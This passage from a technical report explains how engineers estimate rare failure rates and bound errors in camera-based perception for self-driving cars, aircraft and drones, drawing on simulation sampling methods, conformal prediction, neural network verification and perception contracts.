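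Adaptive methods learn from earlier runs which conditions to favour. Delecki and colleagues built one that chooses the disturbance at each moment based on the current situation, and tested it with 50,000 runs per estimate. In one test, a car approached a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and the simulation varied the pedestrian's movement and the errors in the position and speed that the car perceived. In another, an aircraft had to avoid an intruder that it perceived perfectly. The true failure probabilities were about 6 in 100,000 for the car and about 2 in 100,000 for the aircraft.

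| Method | Average error, crosswalk | Average error, aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 28% | 54% |
| Cross-entropy method (an older adaptive method) | 22% | 26% |
| Delecki and colleagues' method | 9% | 18% |

A simpler test with a pendulum shows how an adaptive method can go wrong. The pendulum could fall to either side, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it to only one, and its estimates were on average 54% too low. The estimates also varied little between repetitions, so repeating the calculation as a check would have made a developer more confident in a wrong result.

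### Splitting

Splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by simulating a series of less rare ones that lead to it. Suppose a drone has a near-collision in one encounter in a million. The developer defines six levels of decreasing separation from the other aircraft, the last being the near-collision itself, so that a tenth of the runs that reach one level go on to the next. Of 5,400 initial runs, about 540 reach the first level. The simulator then starts 5,400 new runs from the moments when those 540 reached it, with new random disturbances, and repeats the process for each remaining level. The estimated probability is the product of the six shares, here 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. In the ideal case, where the levels' errors are independent, these 32,400 runs give a relative standard error of 10%.

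*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) calls this variant Fixed Effort and warns that the efficiency of splitting depends strongly on the choice of levels. The levels have to be based on a measure that indicates danger before the failure happens. Separation works well for a drone that turns slightly too late, but badly for a detector that suddenly loses an aircraft at close range, because the runs that end in a near-collision look like all the others until the detection is lost.

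### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard levels of splitting with gradual ones. In their method, f(x) scores how safe a run was, and the run is a failure if f(x) is no higher than a threshold γ. At each stage, the method draws conditions in proportion to

p(x) · exp(−β · max(0, f(x) − γ))

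With β = 0, this is ordinary operation. As β grows, safe runs become rarer, especially those with a wide margin, while failures keep their full weight. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a set of samples from ordinary operation and simulate them.
2. Raise β as far as possible without letting the samples' average weight fall below a fixed fraction.
3. Copy the more dangerous samples and drop the safer ones.
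4. Move each sample in small steps towards lower safety scores, using the gradient of f (the direction in which the score changes fastest), while still favouring conditions that are common in operation.
5. Train a neural network to transform the samples into a standard bell curve, which makes consecutive stages overlap more.
6. Use samples from both stages to estimate the ratio of their total weights. This comparison is the "bridge".
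7. Return to step 2 until a set share of the samples are failures.

The failure probability is the product of all the ratios and the final share of failures. With three ratios of 0.03 and a final share of 40%, it would be 0.03³ × 0.4 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

The researchers gave neural bridge sampling and plain simulation the same number of runs, at most about 100,000, and repeated each estimate ten times. The typical errors below are the square roots of the researchers' reported mean squared errors. The saving is the number of plain simulation runs that would match one run of neural bridge sampling.

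| System | Failure probability | Typical error, plain | Typical error, neural bridge | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical test function | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 7% | 230 |
| Small car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 31% | 2.6 |
| Rocket 1, landing in wind | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 10% | 110 |
| Rocket 2, landing in wind | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 9% | 11 |
| AttentionAgentRacer | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 48% | 4.8 |
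| WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 35% | 7.8 |

The last two systems are neural networks that steer a car around a simulated racetrack from images, so they are the closest to this report's subject. A failure in these tests was a low score in the game, not a crash. The saving on both systems is modest. One likely reason is that the program that draws the images provides no gradient, so the researchers had to approximate it with a second statistical model. A photorealistic simulator for testing cameras may well have the same problem. The racing results are also less certain than the others because only two million plain runs were available as a reference. At these rates, that many runs contain about 50 failures for one system and 19 for the other, so the errors in the table cover the scatter of the estimates but not their bias.

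Even so, the racing test shows why the rate of rare failures should be estimated separately from the average score. The two networks had almost the same average score (903 and 899), but one failed about 2.6 times as often as the other.

*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024), a Waymo study, combines estimating the failure rate with searching for new problems. Its method starts with 44,911 recorded stretches of driving and uses a statistical model to predict the results of those not yet simulated. It next simulates stretches where the prediction is uncertain and many similar stretches exist, using simulators that need less computation where they are informative enough. The method found ten times as many problems as plain simulation or importance sampling, and the variance of its rate estimate was 15 times smaller than with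 plain simulation and six times smaller than with importance sampling. The estimate covers only the recorded driving, so conditions missing from the recordings are counted as never occurring.

A low simulated crash rate may also not account for perception errors at all. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to make dangerous situations more frequent in simulated traffic, then corrects the crash rate to account for this. The test assesses the vehicle's decisions and assumes that its systems work without errors, so a car that passes could still overlook a pedestrian in fog.

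### Searches that find failures without a rate

Adaptive stress testing trains a program to find the most likely way to make a system fail. Over many simulated runs, the program adds disturbances, such as errors in the position of a nearby car. It receives a higher reward for likelier disturbances and a penalty if a run ends without a collision. The penalty grows with the distance by which the vehicles missed each other.

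Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In their simulations, a car cut in front of the truck while random noise distorted the truck's estimate of its position. They also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a model similar to an image generator to produce noise that brings the vehicles progressively closer together.

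| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

The 94.6% is the success rate of a program trained to cause collisions. It would be just as high if the same noise occurred once in a billion encounters. Only the plain runs give direct evidence of the failure rate, and they show no more than that it is below about 0.15% for this scenario and noise. To estimate the failure rate from the search results, the developer would have to know how likely the search was to produce each noise pattern and weight every collision accordingly.

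Searches are still useful for repairs. Warner and colleagues grouped the noise patterns that caused collisions and found that errors in the car's distance ahead mattered more than errors to the side. They attributed five of the nine collisions from the diffusion method to the planner, because the truck's brakes could still have prevented them. Adaptive stress testing tended to find the same kind of failure repeatedly, so the number of collisions it produces is a poor measure of how many different weaknesses exist.

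### A map of failures on a runway

Another approach is to map the conditions in which a system fails. In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues applied SYSAI, a NASA tool, to a network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centre line of a runway. The network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line, and a simple controller then steers the aircraft. All the tests took place in the flight simulator X-Plane.

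In separate experiments, the researchers varied the starting position and heading, the brightness and contrast of the image, the time of day, and the position of a ten-pixel-wide black square representing dirt on the lens. For each run, they recorded the largest distance from the centre line. SYSAI fits a statistical model to these results and uses it to choose the next run, preferably near the estimated boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. This maps the boundary in detail with few runs, because SYSAI rarely tests conditions that are clearly safe or clearly unsafe.

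No straight line separated the good combinations of brightness and contrast from the bad ones, so a simple limit on each could exclude safe combinations or admit dangerous ones. In most failed runs, the aircraft drifted left and ended up in the grass. Dirt had little effect in most positions but a drastic effect near the horizon and the front wheel. The network was trained on images taken at 9 a.m. and did well until about 1 p.m., when the wing began to cast a shadow on the runway and the success rate dropped sharply. Simulating afternoon light only as a change in brightness would have missed this failure.

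To estimate the failure rate in the aircraft's service, the developer would have to combine the map with the frequency of each condition, such as the share of flights that taxi in the afternoon. The experiments also provide no evidence of how the network would perform with a real camera, because its training images, like the test images, came from X-Plane.

### The gap between simulated and real images

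A simulated pedestrian may be easier or harder to detect than a real one. CARLA, the simulator in the stop-sign experiment, leaves out motion blur, so a detector that fails on blurred images would perform better there than on the road. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) warns that a failure in simulation may also not occur in real data. It proposes searching labelled real recordings for the same situation and checking whether the detector fails there too.

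Paired tests measure the gap directly. The developer runs an encounter on a test track, reproduces it in the simulator and compares the two results. Suppose 1,000 pairs turn out like this:

| | Simulated car stops | Simulated car fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real car stops | 965 | 15 |
| Real car fails | 15 | 5 |

The simulated and real failure rates are both 2%, so comparing them would not reveal that the simulation reproduced only five of the 20 real failures. If the developer fixes every failure that the simulation showed, the simulated rate falls to zero, but the real rate falls only to 1.5%.

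Overall rates on the road and in simulation are also hard to compare precisely. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an example in which 500 road scenarios produce 17 near-misses (3.4%) and 2,000 simulated ones produce 45 (2.25%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to +2.9 percentage points, so we can't conclude that the simulation is accurate to within two points, even though near-misses are far more common than crashes.

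Recent methods use pairs to correct a large simulated sample. In its simplest form, the calculation is

corrected rate = simulated rate in all runs + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

If 100,000 simulated encounters have a failure rate of 1.5%, and the real rate is 0.6 percentage points above the simulated one in paired real and simulated encounters, the corrected rate is 2.1%. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used this idea to test robot arms and needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials. The method did not reduce the number of real trials when the simulation was too inaccurate.

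Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, also adjust how much the simulated results count. With n pairs, k further simulated runs and a correlation ρ between real and simulated results, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · (1 − ρ²·k/(k + n)) · (variance of the real results)

Simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.995 for a car's average distance from the nearest other vehicle at intersections. With 781 extra simulated runs, 138 real drives gave as much information as 807 real drives alone. For a walking robot, the correlation was 0.07, and adding simulated runs saved almost no real ones.

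These methods work much less well for rare failures. Every drive provides a measurement of the average distance to other vehicles, but a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁴ will probably not occur in 1,000 pairs. Even if those pairs contain no real failure that the simulation missed, the 3/n rule implies that such failures could still occur in up to 0.3% of encounters, 30 times the braking car's target. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁴ would take 30,000 pairs, as many real encounters as a test without simulation would need. Luo and colleagues limit their claims to averages and treat rare, severe outcomes as a separate task.

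A more cautious method calculates an upper bound on the failure probability from measurements of each subsystem and allows for the simulator's errors. The bounds in *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (2022) are usually too large for safety-critical uses, but they can expose a bad system before expensive road tests begin.

### Errors in the assumed frequencies

Even a perfect simulator gives the wrong rate if p(x) is wrong. In the fog example, the estimate is proportional to the assumed frequency of fog with a low sun. If these conditions occur in three encounters in 10,000 instead of the assumed one, the true failure probability is 3 × 10⁻⁶, and running more simulations will not correct the estimate.

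Small errors in the assumed distribution can cause much larger errors in the estimated failure probability when a failure depends on extreme values. Suppose the car crashes only if its distance error exceeds 4.75 standard deviations of a bell curve, which has a probability of 10⁻⁶. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than assumed, the probability is nearly eight times as high. Errors also multiply over time. The crosswalk test had 100 time steps, and the weight of a run is the product of the weights at each step. If the assumed probability of the dangerous disturbances is 5% too low at every step, the weight is too low by a factor of 1/0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 170.

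How long errors last also matters. Warner and colleagues chose a noise level meant as an upper limit instead of measuring the truck's sensors, so any sensor within the limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one. However, their model draws the noise independently at each step, whereas real camera errors often persist from one image to the next, like the misses in the earlier tracker example. A sensor can therefore stay within the limit and still be far more dangerous.

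Developers can at least check how sensitive their estimate is to the assumed frequencies, p(x). In importance sampling, p(x) affects only the weights, so they can recalculate the estimate for other frequencies without new runs, as long as the simulation covered the relevant conditions well. If weather records put the frequency of fog with a low sun between one in 20,000 encounters and one in 2,000, the estimate in the example ranges from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is much wider than the 10% standard error.

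## Bounding the error of a single output

Test drives and simulations estimate how often a vision system fails over many encounters. In a single encounter, the planner acts on one output, such as the box around a pedestrian, and needs a bound on that box's error to leave enough room. Engineers have three methods for bounding this error. Conformal prediction uses the system's errors on held-out examples to calculate a margin, which it adds to the output. Formal verification proves what a network can output for every image in a defined set. Adversarial testing searches such a set for images that the network gets wrong, and some researchers treat the resulting failure rate as an upper limit on the real one.

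| Method | What it provides | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | A margin that contains the true box in a chosen share of cases, on average | The held-out examples come from the same conditions as operation |
| Formal verification | A proof for every image in the set | The set includes the images the camera will produce, and the proof tool works correctly |
| Adversarial testing | Actual failures within the set | As an upper limit: the set includes the natural failures, and the search finds enough of the failures in it |

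### Calibrating a margin around a pedestrian

The developer first chooses a tolerable error rate, α, and then calibrates the margin as follows:

1. Collect n pedestrians from separate encounters that played no part in training, and label the true box around each.
2. Run the detector and match each true box to a predicted one.
3. Score each pair by the largest number of pixels by which the true box sticks out of the predicted box on any side.
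4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and use the k-th score as the margin.
5. In operation, extend every predicted box by this margin on all four sides.

The position k comes from the quantile formula

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose a predicted box runs from pixel 400 to 460 horizontally and from 200 to 390 vertically, while the true box runs from 397 to 462 and from 195 to 388. The true box sticks out by 3 pixels on the left, 2 on the right and 5 at the top, so the score is 5. With 99 pedestrians and α = 10%, k is 90. If the 90th score is 8, every box grows by 8 pixels on each side.

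The method works because a new pedestrian from the same source as the other 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the new score has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds regardless of how the network works or whether its errors follow a bell curve.

The planner can convert the margin into metres. In the earlier street images, an adult 1.75 m tall was about 190 pixels tall at 22 m. If the software infers distance from height, a box extended to 206 pixels puts the same adult at 20.3 m. The planner would have to allow for a pedestrian 1.7 m closer than the detector reported, which uses up most of the 2 m margin in the braking formula. (A proof that the controller keeps the car safe can start from a limit like this one.)

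### Why a low error rate needs so many examples

The formula fails if k is larger than n, because the list then has no k-th score and the only safe margin is infinite. A finite margin requires

n ≥ 1/α − 1

At α = 10⁻⁴, the miss rate in the braking example, this requires at least 9,999 calibration examples. With exactly 9,999, the margin equals the largest error among them, so one badly drawn label could set the margin for the whole fleet. The examples also have to be independent, so ten thousand frames of the same 20 pedestrians would not be enough.

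Even 9,999 examples provide less assurance than the number suggests. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have collected, and some sets happen to contain no difficult pedestrians. If the largest of 9,999 scores sets the margin, the probability that the true error rate exceeds 10⁻⁴ is

(1 − 10⁻⁴)⁹⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 37%

The developer needs about 30,000 examples to reduce this probability to 5%, the same number as for a test without a miss. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't reduce the number of examples needed to demonstrate a low failure rate.

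### Margins around runways

In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied the method to landing aircraft. Their landing system crops the image to the detected box and looks for the runway's corners, so a box that cuts off a corner can spoil the estimate of the aircraft's position. They used two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, and set α at 30%, so at least 70% of the extended boxes should contain the whole runway. A box can be extended by an additive margin, which is a fixed number of pixels, or a multiplicative one, which grows with the box.

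| Detector and margin | Runways fully covered | Average margin per side | Average growth in box size |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, additive | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels | 16% |
| YOLOv5, multiplicative | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels | 13% |
| YOLOv6, additive | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels | 13% |
| YOLOv6, multiplicative | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels | 11% |

All four versions exceeded the target, probably because the researchers calibrated each side of the box separately at α/4. This keeps the sum of the four error rates at or below α, but it usually makes the margins wider than necessary. It also requires more data, since a finite margin at α = 10⁻⁴ would need 39,999 examples instead of 9,999.

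Without margins, the detectors had a mean average precision of 97% and 98% on the test images, but this measure did not require a correct detection to contain the whole runway. When that was required, the scores fell to about 1%. Adding margins raised them to between 53% and 57%.

The experiment shows that the method meets its guarantee, but a landing system that may cut off part of the runway in 30% of images is far from safe. A stricter target would need larger margins and much more data. Even using all 2,315 test images for calibration, the method could not have guaranteed an error rate below about 0.17% with four separate margins.

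### An average over conditions

A margin with an overall error rate of 10% can fail much more often in some conditions. Suppose 90% of the calibration pedestrians appear in daylight and 10% at night. If the margin fails for 5% of the daylight pedestrians and 55% of the nighttime ones, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%.

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) points out that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual image without further assumptions. A developer can calibrate day and night separately, but then each needs its own 9,999 examples at α = 10⁻⁴, and the car has to determine which margin applies.

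The average also changes if operating conditions differ from those during calibration. If half of the same car's encounters in winter happen at night, the error rate rises to 30%, even with the same detector and margin. Zouzou and colleagues list this need for matching conditions among the method's limitations.

### Pedestrians the detector never reports

A margin can only enlarge a box the detector has already drawn, so it cannot help with objects the detector misses. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) reports that, against a target of 90%, an additive margin raised the share of detected signals lying wholly inside their boxes from 10.6% to 92.1%, and a multiplicative margin raised it to 89.4%. These figures exclude signals the detector missed. If a detector finds 80% of pedestrians and the margin is large enough to enclose 90% of those, only 72% of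 all pedestrians are inside a box.

Conformal risk control extends the method to other kinds of error, including misses. The developer defines a loss Lᵢ(λ) for each calibration example i, between 0 (no error) and a maximum B. The setting λ makes the system more cautious as it increases, for example by lowering the confidence threshold. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

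The extra B accounts for the largest possible loss on the next example. The average loss in operation is then at most α, provided that operating conditions match those in calibration and that raising λ never increases the loss.

For the braking car, the loss could be 1 if no usable detection arrives before the 22 m mark and 0 otherwise. The developer lowers the threshold until the number of misses plus one, divided by n + 1, is at most 10⁻⁴. This allows no misses with n = 9,999 encounters and nine with n = 99,999. The threshold would therefore have to be low enough to detect nearly all the most difficult pedestrians, and the guarantee does not limit the resulting false alarms.

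Andéol and colleagues tried a simpler loss on everyday photographs from COCO, using 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. Their confidence step chooses a threshold that leaves enough boxes in each image. To limit the average share of missing boxes to 2%, the detector had to keep about 19 boxes per image. This rose to 26 when being even one box short counted as a failure for the whole image. The measured error rates were 1.8% and 1.9%, both within the limit.

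This step counts boxes without checking where they are, so an image with three pedestrians and three boxes around lampposts has a loss of zero. A later step matches each true box to a predicted one and calculates the margin, so a missed pedestrian may be matched to a distant box and increase the margin. The method also depends on the network proposing enough boxes. If it proposes nothing near a pedestrian, even with a very low score, lowering the threshold won't produce a box for that person.

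### Carrying pixel limits through a network

Formal verification covers every image in a defined set instead of testing a sample. The simplest set contains every image that differs from a photograph by no more than a fixed amount, ε, in each pixel. The verification tool calculates lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value across the set, layer by layer, until it has a range for the output.

Suppose two pixels have values x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. One neuron calculates a = x₁ − x₂, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Another calculates b = x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0.5 and 0.9. If the output is b − a, the tool subtracts the highest a from the lowest b, and the lowest a from the highest b, which gives a range from 0 to 0.8. If the network reports a pedestrian whenever the output is at least 0.1, this range does not prove that it will always report one.

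The range is too wide because a and b depend on the same pixels and cannot reach those extremes together. Their difference, b − a = 2x₂, lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so the network always reports the pedestrian. Linear bound propagation avoids much of this excess width by expressing each neuron's limits as formulas in the pixel values.

Most networks also contain neurons that replace negative values with zero. If a neuron's range includes both negative and positive values, no single straight-line formula describes it exactly. The tool can split the problem into a negative case and a positive case, calculate limits for both, and discard any case it proves safe. This procedure, called branch and bound, can become extremely slow because twenty such neurons can produce about a million combinations, and a large network may have thousands of these neurons. The tool either returns a proof or a *counterexample*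 (an image in the set that breaks the rule), or runs out of time without an answer.

### What current tools can prove

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the current state of these tools. The best performers combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. The largest image classifier in the competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and its tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The competition's object detector is much further from practical use. Its proposers replaced most of the YOLOv2 network with a far smaller one that takes images of 52 × 52 pixels, too small to fit the 190-pixel pedestrian. The tools must prove that at least one box still reports the same object with sufficient confidence.

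Network size alone is a poor predictor of how difficult a proof will be. The table covers classifiers that developers trained specifically to make proofs easier. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs, and ε is in brightness levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The verification tool had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the possible range of the network's error rate after the worst permitted change to each image.

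| Images, network and ε | Correct without changes | Proved correct for all changes | No answer in time | Worst-case errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard, 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 27.4 to 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10, wide, 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 25.4 to 39.7% |
| CIFAR-10, standard, 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 63.2 to 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet, standard, 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 69.8 to 72.2% |

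The wide network is more accurate on unchanged images, but fewer of its images were proved robust, partly because the tool ran out of time more often. It might still be the more robust of the two, but these results are not enough to tell. For the standard network, allowing changes of eight levels instead of two cuts the share of images proved robust almost in half. Training for the larger changes also makes the network much less accurate on unchanged images.

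The programs that produce these proofs can also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and solved 3,164 tasks. Many tools reason about exact numbers, while the vehicle's computer rounds them, so their results may differ when a value is very close to the limit. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

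### From pixels to brightness, blur and fog

Letting every pixel vary separately describes weather poorly. If ε is 8, the set includes noise patterns that no camera would produce but excludes an ordinary brightness change of 30 levels. Developers can describe such a change more directly by placing an extra calculation in front of the network. For brightness, this calculation adds the same number to every pixel, and the tool checks all values of that number within a range. The set then has one unknown instead of thousands, so it can include much larger changes.

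Blur requires a more complicated calculation. *veriFIRE* (2026), a case study of a wildfire detector, starts with the sensor manufacturer's formula for blur, which contains operations that the verification tool does not support. The researchers therefore trained a small network to imitate the formula, using the position, spread and intensity of the blurred target as inputs, and put it in front of the detector. They consider the imitation error negligible compared with the sensor's noise. However, the proof covers only the blur that the small network produces, so it applies to real images only if the network matches the formula and the formula matches the sensor.

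Other tasks in the competition use the same approach. In one, a network generates a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network uses the image to estimate that distance. The tool has to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. A braking car needs nearly the same guarantee, but the proof applies only to images the generator can create. Another task covers camera movement, with shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

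Fog is much harder to describe. A common simple model is

foggy value = t × clear value + (1 − t) × brightness of the fog

where t is the share of light that gets through. Suppose a coat has the value 60, the wall behind it 120 and the fog 200. If t = 0.3, the coat becomes 158 and the wall 176. The coat has changed by 98 levels, far more than the two or eight levels in the table, and the contrast between coat and wall has fallen from 60 to 18. A tool could verify the network for a range of t in this formula. In real fog, however, t depends on the distance to each object, the fog may be patchy, and headlights create bright halos. A proof about pixels or about the formula remains true in fog, but it doesn't apply to an image outside its set.

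Each of these proofs also starts from a particular image or generator. The competition's traffic-sign tasks cover three photographs for each of three networks. A car on the road will see signs that differ by more than a few brightness levels from all of those photographs.

### Attacks as an estimate of the failure rate

Adversarial attacks take less computation than proofs because they only have to find one failure. A typical attack calculates which small change to each pixel would increase the network's error most, makes it and repeats. In a 2023 study in *Artificial Intelligence Review*, researchers used eight kinds of attack to judge whether image classifiers were fit for safety-critical use. They tested a ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 images, and a simpler network on handwritten digits. They ran the attacks against a range of defences, such as adding noise to the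 training images or rounding the network's output, using 100 images for each combination of attack and defence.

None of the configurations met the researchers' safety limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per second for life-threatening situations. Under attack, the ResNet had roughly 100 failures per second and the digit classifier about 0.1. No defence helped against every attack, and the defences generally made the networks less accurate on unchanged images. An attack that used only the network's final answers was about as effective as attacks that had full access to its calculations.

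The researchers argue that dust, lens flare and rain can accidentally produce the same kinds of error as an attacker, so the failure rate under attack is an upper bound on the rate in ordinary use. They present this as a quick alternative to testing millions of images. Their claim about an upper bound is much weaker than their conclusion that these classifiers are unfit. That conclusion is sound, since even the optimistic end of their range, based on unchanged images, was about 10⁻⁴ failures per second, or 100,000 times the limit.

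An attack can find only failures that exist in the set it searches, so its success rate can't exceed the true worst case for that set. The same limit applies to the natural failure rate only if the set includes the changes that occur naturally. Even then, the limit doesn't establish which of the two rates is higher. Suppose attacks succeed on 30 of 100 images, while a perfect search would succeed on 45. The natural failure rate could be 0.1% on a clear day and 60% in fog, which the searched set excludes.

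The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks than theirs may exist, so the measured rate can be too low. They also acknowledge that not all noise makes a network fail, so the measured rate can be far higher than the rate in ordinary driving.

Another problem is that the study's failure rate depends on the computer's speed, because it divides the number of wrong answers by the time the computer needs to classify the images. A network that gets 1% of images wrong has ten failures per second if it processes 1,000 images per second, but 0.1 on a computer that is 100 times slower. A car's camera supplies the same number of images either way. The researchers note that faster hardware would raise the measured failure rate, and that the small improvements from defences came largely from longer processing times. Also, a wrong answer on one image does not always mean a failed encounter.

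Newer work gives direct evidence that a network can fail within the permitted changes even when attacks find no failures. The 2026 competition includes SoundnessBench, a set of tasks whose designers hid counterexamples that standard attacks have difficulty finding. A developer who relied on those attacks would wrongly declare the networks robust. Combining proofs with counterexamples avoids this mistake, as the worst-case column in the table shows. For the standard CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to two levels, the tool bounded the worst-case error rate between 27.4% and 34.0%. An attack alone could have established only the lower figure.

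That range still covers only inputs inside the set. Ladner and colleagues also report a traffic-sign network's error rates on photographs from different countries. It got 3.6% of German signs, 11.8% of Belgian signs and 18.5% of Chinese signs wrong, even though the comparison used only types of sign that also occur in the German collection and nobody had altered the foreign images to fool the network.

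## Bounding what an error does to the vehicle

A developer who knows that a bounding box may be up to 8 pixels too small still has to find out whether the car will stop in time. Perception affects control, which moves the vehicle and changes what the camera records next, in a cycle engineers call a *closed loop*. Some errors disappear within a few cycles and others grow until the vehicle crashes, so the developer has to combine the bound on the error with a model of the vehicle.

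### The cost of a lost frame

Suppose a car drives towards a pedestrian at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), can brake at 7 m/s² and takes ten images a second. It needs v²/(2a) = 13.8 m to stop, so the last safe moment to brake comes when the pedestrian is 13.8 m ahead. (This ignores processing time and the time the brakes need to reach full force.) Each frame without a usable detection after that moment brings the car 1.4 m closer at full speed. After k lost frames, the impact speed is

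√(2 · a · v · k · Δt)

where Δt is the 0.1 s between frames.

| Frames lost | Distance left for braking | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.8 m | 0 |
| 1 | 12.4 m | 16 km/h |
| 2 | 11.0 m | 22 km/h |
| 5 | 6.8 m | 35 km/h |
| 7 | 4.1 m | 42 km/h |
| 10 | None | 50 km/h |

The first lost frame adds 16 km/h and the fifth only about 4 km/h. Each adds the same energy, about a tenth of what the car had at the start, but speed grows with the square root of energy.

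Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in five of the 20 frames around the last safe moment. If the misses are scattered, with detections between them, the car starts braking at most one frame late, as long as one detection is enough to trigger braking and the car keeps braking through short gaps. If the five misses are consecutive and begin at the last safe moment, the car hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h. A tracker that needs three detections to confirm an object adds two more frames of delay, which raises the impact speed to 42 km/h. The same five misses would do no harm if they ended before the last safe moment.

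The dependence between frames that reduces the effective size of a test sample also makes long runs of misses far more likely. If a detector misses 10% of frames independently, the chance that it misses five given consecutive frames is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If it still misses 10% overall but each miss has an 80% chance of continuing into the next frame, the chance is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about one in 24. In the road model by Popov and colleagues, a hazard that the car overlooks between intersections stays overlooked for an average of 0.8 seconds in fast driving and 1.6 seconds in slow driving. At ten frames a second, that is 8 and 16 frames.

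The drone has more time. At a closing speed of 70 m/s, the distance to the other aircraft shrinks by 7 m per frame. If the drone's camera can first detect the aircraft at 1,750 m and the drone must react by 1,400 m, it can lose 50 frames in a row. Five lost frames hardly matter in either pattern, but a cloud that hides the aircraft for six seconds does matter, because the drone then loses 60 frames.

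### Perception contracts

A *perception contract* is a stated limit on perception error within which the controller has been proved to keep the vehicle safe. The developer first works out which errors the controller can tolerate, then measures how often the vision system's errors stay within that limit.

For the braking car, suppose the controller brakes fully as soon as the reported distance is 18 m or less, and does not release the brakes afterwards. The car needs 13.8 m to stop and may travel 1.4 m between two frames. The reported distance can therefore exceed the true one by up to

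18 − 13.8 − 1.4 = 2.8 m

without a collision. Each lost frame uses up another 1.4 m of this tolerance. If the contract allows one lost frame at a time, the distance error may be at most 1.4 m. If it allows two in a row, only 5 cm remains, and no distance error is small enough to make up for three. Underestimating the distance makes the car brake too early, which this contract permits.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give the general definition. A contract M assigns to each true state x of the vehicle a set M(x) of permitted perception outputs. It also needs a set R of safe states in which the controller can keep the vehicle. Two conditions must hold:

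1. *Conformance*: in every state in R, and in all the weather and light that the contract covers, the actual output belongs to M(x).
2. *Correctness*: from every state in R, whichever permitted output the controller receives, its response takes the vehicle to another state in R.

If the vehicle starts in R, the two conditions keep it there at each step, and therefore indefinitely. An engineer can prove correctness from the controller and the equations of motion without analysing the neural network. Conformance depends on the network and the camera, so developers can usually only test it.

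One way to find a contract is to calculate the weakest assumption about perception that would keep the controller safe. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) points out that such assumptions don't account for the perception system in use, so they may require an accuracy that no camera achieves. Mitra's group instead fits the contract to recorded perception errors and then checks whether the controller tolerates them. Researchers have used perception contracts to verify lane keeping, automated drone landing and formation flight.

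Measured conformance to the contract has to be very high. If each frame has a probability δ of breaking the contract, the chance of at least one violation in T frames is at most T × δ, whether or not the frames are independent. To keep that chance below 10⁻⁴ in an encounter of 50 frames, δ must not exceed 2 × 10⁻⁶. This limit is too strict when violations come in runs, so it is better to count the encounters that contain a violation. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁴ then takes 30,000 encounters without a violation. A conformal margin can set the contract's limit on distance error, but it guarantees only an average rate of violations.

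### Correcting perception during the drive

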